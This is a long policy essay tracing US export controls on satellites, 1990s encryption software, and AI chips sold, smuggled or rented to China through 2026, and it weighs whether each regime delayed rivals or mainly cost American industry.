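The ITAR-free label mattered most for launches from China. The French-Italian company Thales Alenia Space built ITAR-free satellites that flew on Long March rockets, and one large American company told the Bureau of Industry and Security that a foreign rival had developed an ITAR-free satellite specifically so that customers could choose a Chinese launch. But in 2013 the American component maker Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million to settle State Department charges of exporting electronics without the required licences. Some of those electronics had gone into Thales satellites sold as ITAR-free. Removing every American part was evidently difficult, and for some years the rule failed to stop exports of parts that it plainly covered.

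### Did the ban hold China back?

In *H200*, an essay named after an Nvidia AI chip, Lewis draws the standard lesson that in satellites, among other cases, the United States gave up markets it could have led, "without affecting opponent capabilities". The surveys partly support the claim about lost markets, but it is too strong to say that opponents' capabilities were unaffected.

China's commercial launch business suffered. In 2010 China made 15 launches, a national record and one more than the United States, but all were for its own programmes. Several things may have kept foreign customers away, including the three earlier failures, but the ban was an obvious obstacle because so many satellites had American parts. The rule also stopped at least one purchase with military value. China tried to buy a constellation of European imaging satellites, and the US government was able to block the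 sale because they contained American technology. A rule with a 25 per cent threshold might have allowed it. China could still buy high-resolution pictures from commercial operators, including two American companies. Similarly, a developer who cannot import a chip may be able to rent one abroad.

Lewis's argument is stronger on China's own space programme. After more than a decade of the strict rule, China launched five navigation satellites and nine Earth-observation satellites in 2010 alone, and it was developing anti-satellite weapons. The Departments of Defense and State drew the opposite conclusion from the same progress, reasoning that if China could advance this far without legal access to American space technology, it would advance further with it. That is plausible, but neither side can show what China would have achieved without the ban. The departments also thought that China had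 often progressed by exploiting foreign technology, some of it obtained illegally, so the ban may have slowed China less than its text suggests.

The United States also lost access to some information. CEPA's *H200* notes that dozens of American experts had been able to inspect and monitor Chinese rockets while American satellites flew on them. The departments saw a similar loss of information in foreign sales, since a country that stops buying American parts also stops revealing to the US government what it is building.

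### The reform of 2013–2014

The strict rule combined a ban aimed at China with a licensing burden on everyone else. The ban accounted for most of the plausible benefits, but the burden on trade with allies caused most of the measurable costs. The 2012 review recommended separating the two. It found that communications satellites without classified components, and less capable imaging satellites, were not critical to national security and that comparable ones were available from other countries. Keeping them on the Munitions List therefore had limited security benefits. The departments wanted to return them to the Commerce Department's list, but only with strict controls on sales to China and other embargoed countries.

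Early in 2013 Congress restored the president's power to move satellites between the lists. New rules in 2014 returned commercial communications satellites, less capable imaging satellites and hundreds of thousands of specific parts to Commerce Department control. Companies could now export many of these to NATO members and other close allies without an individual licence. By the Bureau of Industry and Security's count, 13 of the American space industry's top 20 foreign markets qualified. The 25 per cent threshold also returned for most destinations.

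Congress wrote a policy of denying licences for China into the same law that allowed the reform, and the threshold for American content stayed at zero. A European company would still need a licence to sell China a satellite with a single specially designed American connector, and should expect a refusal. Help with foreign launches, including the investigation of failures, remained on the Munitions List, so an American engineer would still need the State Department's permission to explain why a Chinese fairing had collapsed.

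## Encryption software in the 1990s: controlling something that can be copied

Throughout the 1990s the US government tried to control the export of encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American engineers had needed months of meetings to pass their advice on to China's rocket builders, but a computer program holds know-how in a form that anyone can copy in seconds and use without understanding it. The encryption controls are therefore the closest precedent for controls on the weights of AI models.

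### What exporters could sell

Until the end of 1996 encryption was on the Munitions List, so a company needed the State Department's permission to sell it abroad. A State Department official, quoted by the appeals judge Fletcher (1999) in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, explained that the spread of such products would help intelligence targets such as foreign armed forces, terrorists and drug smugglers keep information from the US government. The government therefore wanted foreign messages to stay readable, which is a different aim from staying ahead in cryptography. An eavesdropper gains from every message sent with weak encryption or none, even if a careful minority uses something better.

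The limit was on key length. Products with keys longer than 40 bits were on the Munitions List, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. The government considered stronger products case by case and allowed some with 56-bit keys for purposes such as financial transactions. These used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's cipher for sensitive but unclassified data.

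A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1. If a cipher has no hidden flaw, an eavesdropper can only try one key after another. A key of *n* bits has 2<sup>n</sup> possible values, so each added bit doubles the work. Going from 40 to 56 bits multiplies the work by 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536.

*Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) estimated the cost of finding an encryption key by trial and error with the hardware of the day. For $10,000, an attacker could set up 25 programmable chips that each tested 30 million keys a second, or 750 million in total. On average, a search has to cover half of the possible keys. For a 40-bit key that is about 550 billion, which those chips could test in 12 minutes. A 56-bit key would take 65,536 times as long, or about a year and a half.

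| Attacker's budget and hardware | Average time, 40-bit key | Average time, 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000, off-the-shelf chips | 12 minutes | 1.5 years |
| $300,000, off-the-shelf chips | 24 seconds | 19 days |
| $300,000, custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million, custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |

Blaze and colleagues thought an intelligence agency might spend $300 million on a machine to find encryption keys. Such a machine could find a 56-bit key in 12 seconds but would need nearly two quadrillion years to find a 128-bit key. Yet encrypting a message with a 128-bit key takes hardly more computing than encrypting it with a 40-bit key.

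A limit on key length that let American intelligence read messages also let other people read them. Two French graduate students recovered a 40-bit key from Netscape's web software in a few days, using idle time on their school's computers. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit DES message in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000, according to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*. The machine tested 92 billion keys a second and found the right one after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. An average search would have taken four and a half days, much longer than Blaze and colleagues had estimated for a machine at that price. But the machine could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds.

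### How PGP got out

In 1991 the US Senate was considering a bill that urged manufacturers of secure communications equipment to build in access for the government. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, feared that strong encryption would soon be illegal in the United States. That June he released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program he had written for encrypting e-mail. He wanted it to spread widely enough "to inoculate the body politic", he explained in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a statement for a later lawsuit. Someone posted the program the same month on Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. By October 1993 a correspondent in Latvia had told him that people had it from the Baltic to the Far East.

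The Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years on suspicion of exporting a munition, and its officers detained and questioned him at an airport near Washington. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving reasons. In *News Release*, his lawyer, Dubois (1996), guessed that they might not have wanted to risk a ruling that posting a program on an American site is not an export. Dubois also warned that exporting encryption software was still illegal. A conviction might have deterred other programmers, but it would not have removed the copies of PGP already in circulation.

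Meanwhile, Zimmermann had found a gap in the rules. Programmers write software as source code, text that people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into object code, which a computer can run. The State Department had already allowed the export of a textbook containing printed encryption source code. But when an engineer named Karn asked to export essentially the same code on a floppy disk, the government classified the disk as a defence article.

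In 1995 MIT Press published the complete source code of PGP as a $55 book, in a typeface a scanner could read. Zimmermann wrote in the preface that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book anyone could find in a library. MIT Press had asked the State Department to confirm that the book was exempt. More than a year later it had no answer, and Zimmermann heard informally that the three agencies involved could not agree.

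In *new source of PGP sourcecode*, Hortmann (1995), a mathematician at the University of Bremen, described reconstructing PGP by scanning the book of its source code. The foreword warned that the book might not be exportable, but international book distributors seemed to ignore the warning.

Activists used the same method on a larger scale with PGP 5.0 in 1997. They bought its source code in 12 printed volumes totalling 6,000 pages and took them to Norway to scan, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. About 80 volunteers corrected the scanner's mistakes until the code compiled, according to a cryptography mailing list post, *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997). The volumes came out in mid-June and the program was running by mid-August, so the control delayed its legal arrival abroad by about two months.

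### The 1996 transfer and the price of 56 bits

At the end of 1996, the State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) removed all but military encryption from the Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, the predecessor of BIS, took over the rest. Its *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control* (1996) loosened controls less than the transfer suggested. Companies could export mass-market software with 40-bit keys after a single review, which might take only seven days. For the next two years they could also export 56-bit products, but only if they committed to "key recovery" and showed progress towards it every six months. Key-recovery products let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's knowledge.

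The bureau also denied encryption the usual exemptions. Commerce's rules excluded most published software, but encryption software stayed under control even after publication. The 25 per cent threshold for American content didn't apply either. President Clinton rejected the objection that comparable products were available abroad, determining that exports could still do harm and that the facts about those products were too sensitive to disclose or to let a court review.

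Printed source code remained exempt, but the same code on a disk was not, and the bureau reserved the right to control print that a scanner could read. It justified treating encryption software differently by citing the software's "functional capacity to encrypt information" rather than any ideas the code might express. In September 1998, the bureau's rule *Encryption Items* (1998) allowed exports of encryption with any key length to banks and financial institutions in listed countries. By then, exporters had complained that Commerce was slower than the State Department and asked for more paperwork.

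### What foreigners were selling

While the government kept its evidence on foreign availability secret, researchers at George Washington University collected their own. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in 29 countries in December 1997. Britain had 139 and Germany 104. At least 167 products used ciphers that the researchers classed as strong, most of them Triple DES, which applies DES three times with two or three different keys. Another of the strong ciphers, IDEA, came from Switzerland. The researchers also found 512 foreign companies in at least 67 countries that made or distributed encryption products, and judged the foreign products comparable in average quality to American ones.

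Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group, paid for part of the survey. The survey also counted products rather than sales, so an obscure program counted as much as a widely used one. Only about a fifth of the products, 167 in all, were demonstrably strong, but a buyer needed only one. A government that wanted to keep strong encryption from foreign armies or organised criminals had no way to stop them from getting one of these products.

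### What the courts decided about code

Two academics challenged the rules as violations of free speech. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, had written Snuffle, an encryption program whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output from which nobody can recover the input. Snuffle turned such a function into an encryption program, and Bernstein wrote it partly to show that the distinction was absurd. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, his plain-English instructions and his academic paper, though it later dropped its claim over the paper.

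Bernstein sued in 1995 and won three times before the same district judge, who ruled first that source code is speech under the First Amendment, then that the State Department's licensing system was unconstitutional, and finally that the Commerce Department's replacement was too. An appeals panel agreed, two to one, in May 1999. Judge Fletcher's opinion held that licensing source code was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts very rarely accept. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy. The President could take unlimited time to decide an application, and no court could review a refusal.

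Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow. She wrote that much software expresses nothing, and the court took no view on object code. Judge Nelson argued in dissent that most people who obtain encryption source code want to use it to keep messages secret and have no interest in discussing it, so exporting it is closer to conduct than to speech.

In September 1999, less than five months after the panel's opinion, an order by Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the rehearing could take place. The court sent the case back to the district court in April 2000, and in 2003 the district judge held that Bernstein had no standing to challenge the new rules, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department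 of Justice*.

The other plaintiff, Peter Junger, taught law in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on the website of his course on computers and the law. Commerce told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. He lost in the district court and won on appeal in April 2000. Chief Judge Martin (2000), in *Peter D. Junger, Plaintiff-appellant, v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce*, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. He added that courts should still consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The evidence did not settle whether national security outweighed free speech in this case, and the court sent it back for a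 decision under the new rules.

Junger therefore remains precedent that source code is protected speech, but neither case produced a lasting appeals ruling that the encryption controls were unconstitutional. Both courts also relied on programmers' ability to read source code, so their rulings don't settle whether the First Amendment covers model weights.

### The rules of January 2000

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which overtook both lawsuits, removed most of the controls. After a technical review, companies could sell encryption of any key length to any foreign buyer except a government, and could sell widely available retail products to governments as well. Sales to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria remained prohibited. The rule also dropped the demand that companies provide for key recovery in exchange for permission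 to export longer keys.

Source code that anyone could use without paying a royalty no longer needed even a review. Its author only had to send the bureau a copy or the web address by the time of posting. The bureau also said that posting code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to a banned destination. It said it made the change partly because of the rise of open-source software, which programmers in many countries develop together in public.

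The regulations' treatment of published encryption code began with this rule, which removed most of the difference between encryption and other published software in return for a notice. Because of this dispute, today's exclusion for published material still has a special clause for some encryption software. A developer who publishes model weights, by contrast, does not have to send any notice.

### Failure or delay?

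The control failed almost at once against people who actively wanted strong encryption. They could get PGP for free from 1991, and commercial products later. Human rights groups used PGP to protect witnesses in Guatemala and Burma, and the terrorists and smugglers the State Department worried about could download it just as easily.

Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser or e-mail program, and in the 1990s American companies made most of those programs. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, found that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. The German company Brokat grew from almost nothing to half of the European internet-banking market because it offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's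 browsers. Brokat's success is evidence of both leakage and delay, because the banks got strong encryption but had to buy it separately, and customers without such a supplier were left with weak encryption.

For a government that wanted to read foreign messages, this delay was the purpose of the policy. Its length is hard to establish. Eight and a half years passed between PGP's release and the rules of January 2000, but few ordinary users had much to encrypt before the web became popular in the middle of the decade, so three to five years seems a more reasonable guess. There is no public record of how much intelligence the government gained in that time.

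To serve foreign customers legally, American companies had built weak "export-grade" encryption modes into web software, and many programs kept them long after the reason for them disappeared in 2000. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited these modes. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on a method of encryption. An attacker positioned between them could alter those opening messages so that they fell back on a 512-bit export-grade key. That is short for public-key encryption, which can be attacked with mathematical shortcuts and so needs far longer keys than ciphers like DES. By 2015 an attacker could break such a key in hours with rented computers and then read the traffic. The weak modes left American users exposed along with everyone else.

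### Code and weights

Encryption software and model weights are both easy to copy and impossible to recall. But encryption needs very little computing power. Zimmermann called it "just simple arithmetic" for digital hardware, and any personal computer of the 1990s could do it. Someone in Moscow who downloaded PGP in 1991 could do everything with it that someone in Boston could. 128-bit encryption needs hardly more computing than 40-bit, so limiting foreigners' computers would not have weakened their encryption. A large AI model needs many chips to serve many users, so the government can still use hardware controls to limit its use after the weights are public, an option it never had with encryption.

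A leaked cipher keeps its value longer than a leaked model. In 1991, nobody expected computers to become fast enough for an eavesdropper to try every 128-bit key, so a foreign user with one good program did not need the next one. A downloaded model falls behind as soon as developers release better ones, and its user must then wait for someone to publish a newer model or find the chips to train one.

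Export controls delayed strong encryption in ordinary products because American companies made those products and had to obey American law. Chinese companies now publish many of the best open-weight models, and the US government cannot make them release weaker versions, as it made American companies do with 40-bit encryption.

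## The US chip rules from 2022 to 2026

The US government can still require American companies to sell only weaker chips to China. Nvidia, the most important of these companies, designs most of the chips that developers use for AI. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has repeatedly changed how powerful those chips can be and how it measures their performance.

### October 2022: fast chips with fast links

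BIS announced the first rule on 7 October 2022. The rule was meant to keep China from buying or making some advanced chips with military uses, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022). In the announcement, BIS also mentioned China's rapid progress with the largest class of supercomputers.

The rule created the entry 3A090 for chips that met two conditions. A chip's speed, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to reach 4,800. The chip also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) notes that the entry applied only to China, and that BIS would presume against granting most licences.

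The second condition targeted clusters, which had undermined the computer controls of the 1990s. Slow links hamper the training of a large model because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions. Nvidia's A100 had links of 600 GB/s, so the company made the A800, which calculated just as fast but had links of 400 GB/s. It modified its newer H100 in the same way to make the H800. Chinese companies could buy both without a licence for about a year, and their engineers could make up for some of the lost link speed by arranging the work so that chips exchanged less data.

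### October 2023: total processing performance and performance density

BIS closed the gap in October 2023 by dropping link speed from the definition. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that measure. The new rule classified chips by two numbers and by whether a company had designed or marketed them for data centres.

Total processing performance (TPP) is the old speed measure with a clearer definition:

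TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result among them. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern transistors.

The H800 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. Its area is 814 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of about 19.4. Under the 2023 rule, any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. The H800's TPP is more than three times that limit, although the 2022 rule had not covered the chip.

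The density measure is meant to stop manufacturers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. Suppose Nvidia divided the H800's circuits among four smaller chips. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the limit, but its density would still be 19.4, because speed and area would shrink by the same factor. The rule therefore also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their density is 5.92 or more. Nvidia would have to divide the H800 into ten chips to get each one under 1,600, and a customer would have to connect all ten to match one H800's computing power.

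A second, lower level of control covers data-centre chips with a density below 5.92. According to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, it applies if TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 and density is at least 1.6, or if TPP is at least 1,600 and density is at least 3.2. BIS said chips below the 2022 limits had still been useful for training AI with military applications.

The rule left out gaming chips with a TPP below 4,800, and faster ones could qualify for an exception that required the exporter to notify BIS, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). The rule also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, wherever they took delivery, because BIS didn't want them to train their models in data centres elsewhere.

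Nvidia responded with another chip for China, the H20. The table compares it with four others, using Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Covered by 2022 limits | Covered by 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 | No | Yes |
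| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |

The H20's TPP is just under 2,400 and its density just under 3.2. Nvidia reached those figures by taking a chip the size of an H100 and disabling most of its calculating circuits. It could keep the links to other chips at full speed because BIS no longer counted them, and it gave the H20 faster memory than the H100's.

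Inference depends heavily on memory speed because a chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each piece of an answer, and it often spends longer reading than calculating. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for running a finished model. The 2023 rule restricted computing for training, which a download replaces, much more tightly than computing for inference, which a download still requires. This made some sense if the aim was to delay Chinese developers who train their own models, but much less if it was to limit how much AI China could run.

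### The AI Diffusion Rule and its non-enforcement

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere. It divided countries into three groups. Companies could supply 18 close allies with few restrictions, while China and other embargoed countries still faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries, including India and Poland, each got a default allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100 chips at 15,832 TPP each. Governments and trusted data-centre companies could obtain more by accepting security conditions. The rule also contained the control on closed models' weights.

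A worldwide limit makes it harder for Chinese buyers to get chips through third countries, but this one, like the satellite rules, placed much of the burden on friendly customers. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. BIS had not published a replacement by June 2026 (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). The GAO, Congress's auditor, had meanwhile found that the announcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. The GAO can't make BIS enforce anything, so the finding mostly added to exporters' confusion.

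### The H20 ban and its reversal

The new administration was at first stricter about the H20 than the previous one had been. In April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed. The licence requirement dealt with the weakness in the 2023 measures. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell.

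In July the government said it would grant the licences after all, and in August it agreed to take 15 per cent of the proceeds. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. The three-month ban delayed no one by much, but it reminded Chinese customers that American supplies could stop without warning.

### January 2026: case-by-case review

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25 per cent of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20.

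The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s, provided they were already on sale in the United States. AMD's MI325X is within both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 GB/s, while Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds them, at about 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s. The revision made memory speed part of the published rule, with a limit well above the H20's speed.

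An exporter must meet several conditions to get the easier review. The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the total TPP of the same product that the company has shipped to American customers since launch. The exporter must also certify that the sale won't delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. The cap applies to each product separately and counts all past American sales, so the total China may buy grows with every new model that qualifies.

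Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test a sample of the chips to confirm their speed, memory and links. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China. This route also lets the US government collect its 25 per cent as a tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

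The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, describe how the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and list remote users from China and seven other countries. A laboratory test can't show what a buyer in Shenzhen does with a genuine H200, though it would have exposed the false model number on Toshiba's milling machines. To learn how the chips are used, BIS depends largely on information from the buyer, much as it did with Russian purchasers of supercomputers in the 1990s.

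One condition applies when the buyer rents out the chips as a cloud service. The exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will transfer model weights trained on the chips to any user not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a developer who rented licensed H200s from publishing the weights of a model trained on them. The rule doesn't mention publication, and it's hard to see how an American exporter could prevent it.

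The stated purpose had also changed. In 2022 BIS wanted to deny China certain chips because of their military uses. In 2026 it said it wanted to preserve American technological superiority and ensure that China's computing capabilities would not exceed those of the United States. A cap of 50 per cent fits this second aim. It would let China's computing volume grow quickly as long as American volume grew too.

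### Chinese-owned firms abroad

The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies that take delivery outside China. But some exporters doubted that they needed a licence for such sales, because the Diffusion Rule had moved part of the 2023 headquarters requirement to another section of the regulations, and BIS had then announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance clarifying that its non-enforcement policy had never covered companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company were in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Sellers therefore still needed a licence to supply such a company's subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) notes that BIS also reminded exporters how to report their own past violations, which may mean it expected some to have made such sales.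 BIS allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using chips they already had.

The guidance covered who receives the chips. A Chinese developer could still rent them in someone else's data centre, and BIS did not address this until its November 2026 rule on remote access.

### What China was allowed to buy and what it bought

BIS approved the sale of about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million that exporters had asked to sell. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the figures in November. If every approved chip were at least as fast as an H200, together they would have more than 17 times the computing power that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed India by default over three years.

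The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it astonishing that over 30 per cent of the chips "sent to China" had gone to such companies. That figure is correct as a share of the chips approved, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the committee's records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped".

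For several months, the Chinese government was the obstacle to H200 sales. In May, Reuters reported that no H200s had arrived, although Washington had cleared about ten buyers. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Around the same time, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number. Each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still pursuing self-sufficiency.

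ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries of H200 chips in August. The US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The chips could go to Hong Kong, but according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, the city lacked the electricity to run them.

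Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or about a tenth of the number that BIS had approved by May. On 17 November Colette Kress, the company's interim chief executive, said without explanation that it was no longer shipping them. Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as chief executive, returned within days, but Nvidia has not announced that the shipments will resume.

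### The dispute over selling weaker chips

Huang has long been the best-known advocate of selling chips to China. He argues that Chinese companies will come to depend on American chips if they can buy them, and that a ban gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected home market in which to improve. "Shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad", he said, as quoted in ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written evidence to the Senate in December 2026, he accepted that the United States should get the best chips first and have more of them than any other country, but argued that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology.

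Members of the Trump administration support this view. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, also opposed a House bill to restrict chip exports. He agreed with the complaint that it would limit the president's options against China, according to ArcaMax.

Opponents think the sales give China the input its AI developers most lack. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told a hearing in January that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely. His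 committee voted 42 to 2 for the bill that Sacks opposed. At the December hearing, transcribed by Hendrix (2026) in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the Republican chairman Tim Scott and the senior Democrat Elizabeth Warren both condemned letting advanced chips reach China.

Nvidia and Anthropic both have money at stake, since Nvidia wants Chinese customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. Mast and his fellow chairman Rick Crawford said after a classified briefing in April that the controls had strengthened the American lead (Crawford and Mast, 2026, *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*), but outsiders can't check what they heard.

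The effect of Nvidia's sales to China depends on whether Chinese chipmakers can already sell everything they make. If Huawei has unsold stock, each Nvidia chip displaces one of Huawei's and deprives it of revenue and experience. But if chips are so scarce in China that Huawei can sell its whole output anyway, Nvidia's sales add to the country's computing power. Requests for 3.4 million chips in six months suggest a severe shortage, even allowing for exporters who asked for more than they expected to sell.

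Beijing's behaviour also counts against Huang's argument. The Chinese government held the H200 back for months and then rationed it, to relieve a shortage without giving up on Chinese suppliers. Cheap access to good American chips can keep China dependent only if Beijing lets companies buy as many as they like. The United States may therefore be able to decide whether to ease China's shortage, but it has much less influence over whether China builds its own industry.

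The argument about dependence is stronger for users outside China. Developers usually adapt a model to the chips they have, and if they publish it, it will be easiest for others to run on the same kind. A Chinese open-weight model built for Nvidia's chips therefore brings Nvidia new customers in countries such as Brazil or Indonesia, who could go to Huawei if the model were built for Huawei's chips instead. The United States would gain commercially, and perhaps have some influence over foreign data centres, but it would also be helping Chinese developers train models that compete with American ones.

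## Smuggled and rented chips: how restricted computing power reached Chinese developers

Chinese developers always had sources of American computing power besides licensed sales. Smugglers brought restricted chips into China, and data-centre companies in other countries rented chips to Chinese customers over the internet. The United States can no longer control how a chip is used once it has been smuggled into China, but a rented chip stays in a place such as Malaysia or Texas, where its owner can still cut off the customer.

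Shipping a restricted chip to China without a licence was illegal, but until November 2026 renting one out mostly wasn't. Wiley explains why in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS advised in January 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside the export regulations. The customer received the results of a calculation but no chip, program code or controlled know-how, so BIS did not consider this an export. A company in Shenzhen could therefore rent thousands of H100s in Singapore even though it could not legally buy them.

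### Estimates of smuggling

In 2023, AI chip smuggling appeared to be small in scale. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) thought independent entrepreneurs did most of it, but expected larger and better-organised networks once AI became more important to the Chinese state and armed forces.

Grunewald and Fist made a new estimate for the same think tank, CNAS (2025), using press reports and online advertisements for restricted chips. Sellers who stated a quantity claimed to have an average of about 1,200 chips per advertisement for servers and 400 for separate cards. These figures implied that about 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024, though sellers may exaggerate and several may advertise the same stock. Because the data were so poor, Grunewald and Fist used a probabilistic model, which takes a range of values for each uncertain quantity and produces a range of totals.

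In April 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, published an estimate of how many AI chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. It measured them in H100-equivalents, so a chip with half an H100's computing power counts as half. Indictments and press reports accounted for about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then adjusted that figure to account for undetected smuggling and for missing chips that may never have reached China.

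*No Red Flags*, from the consultancy SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), puts the amount of restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China still higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so that much power would run about 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so any among those counted would raise the total in H100-equivalents.

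| Source | Period | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2023 | None given | Hundreds to low thousands of chips |
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
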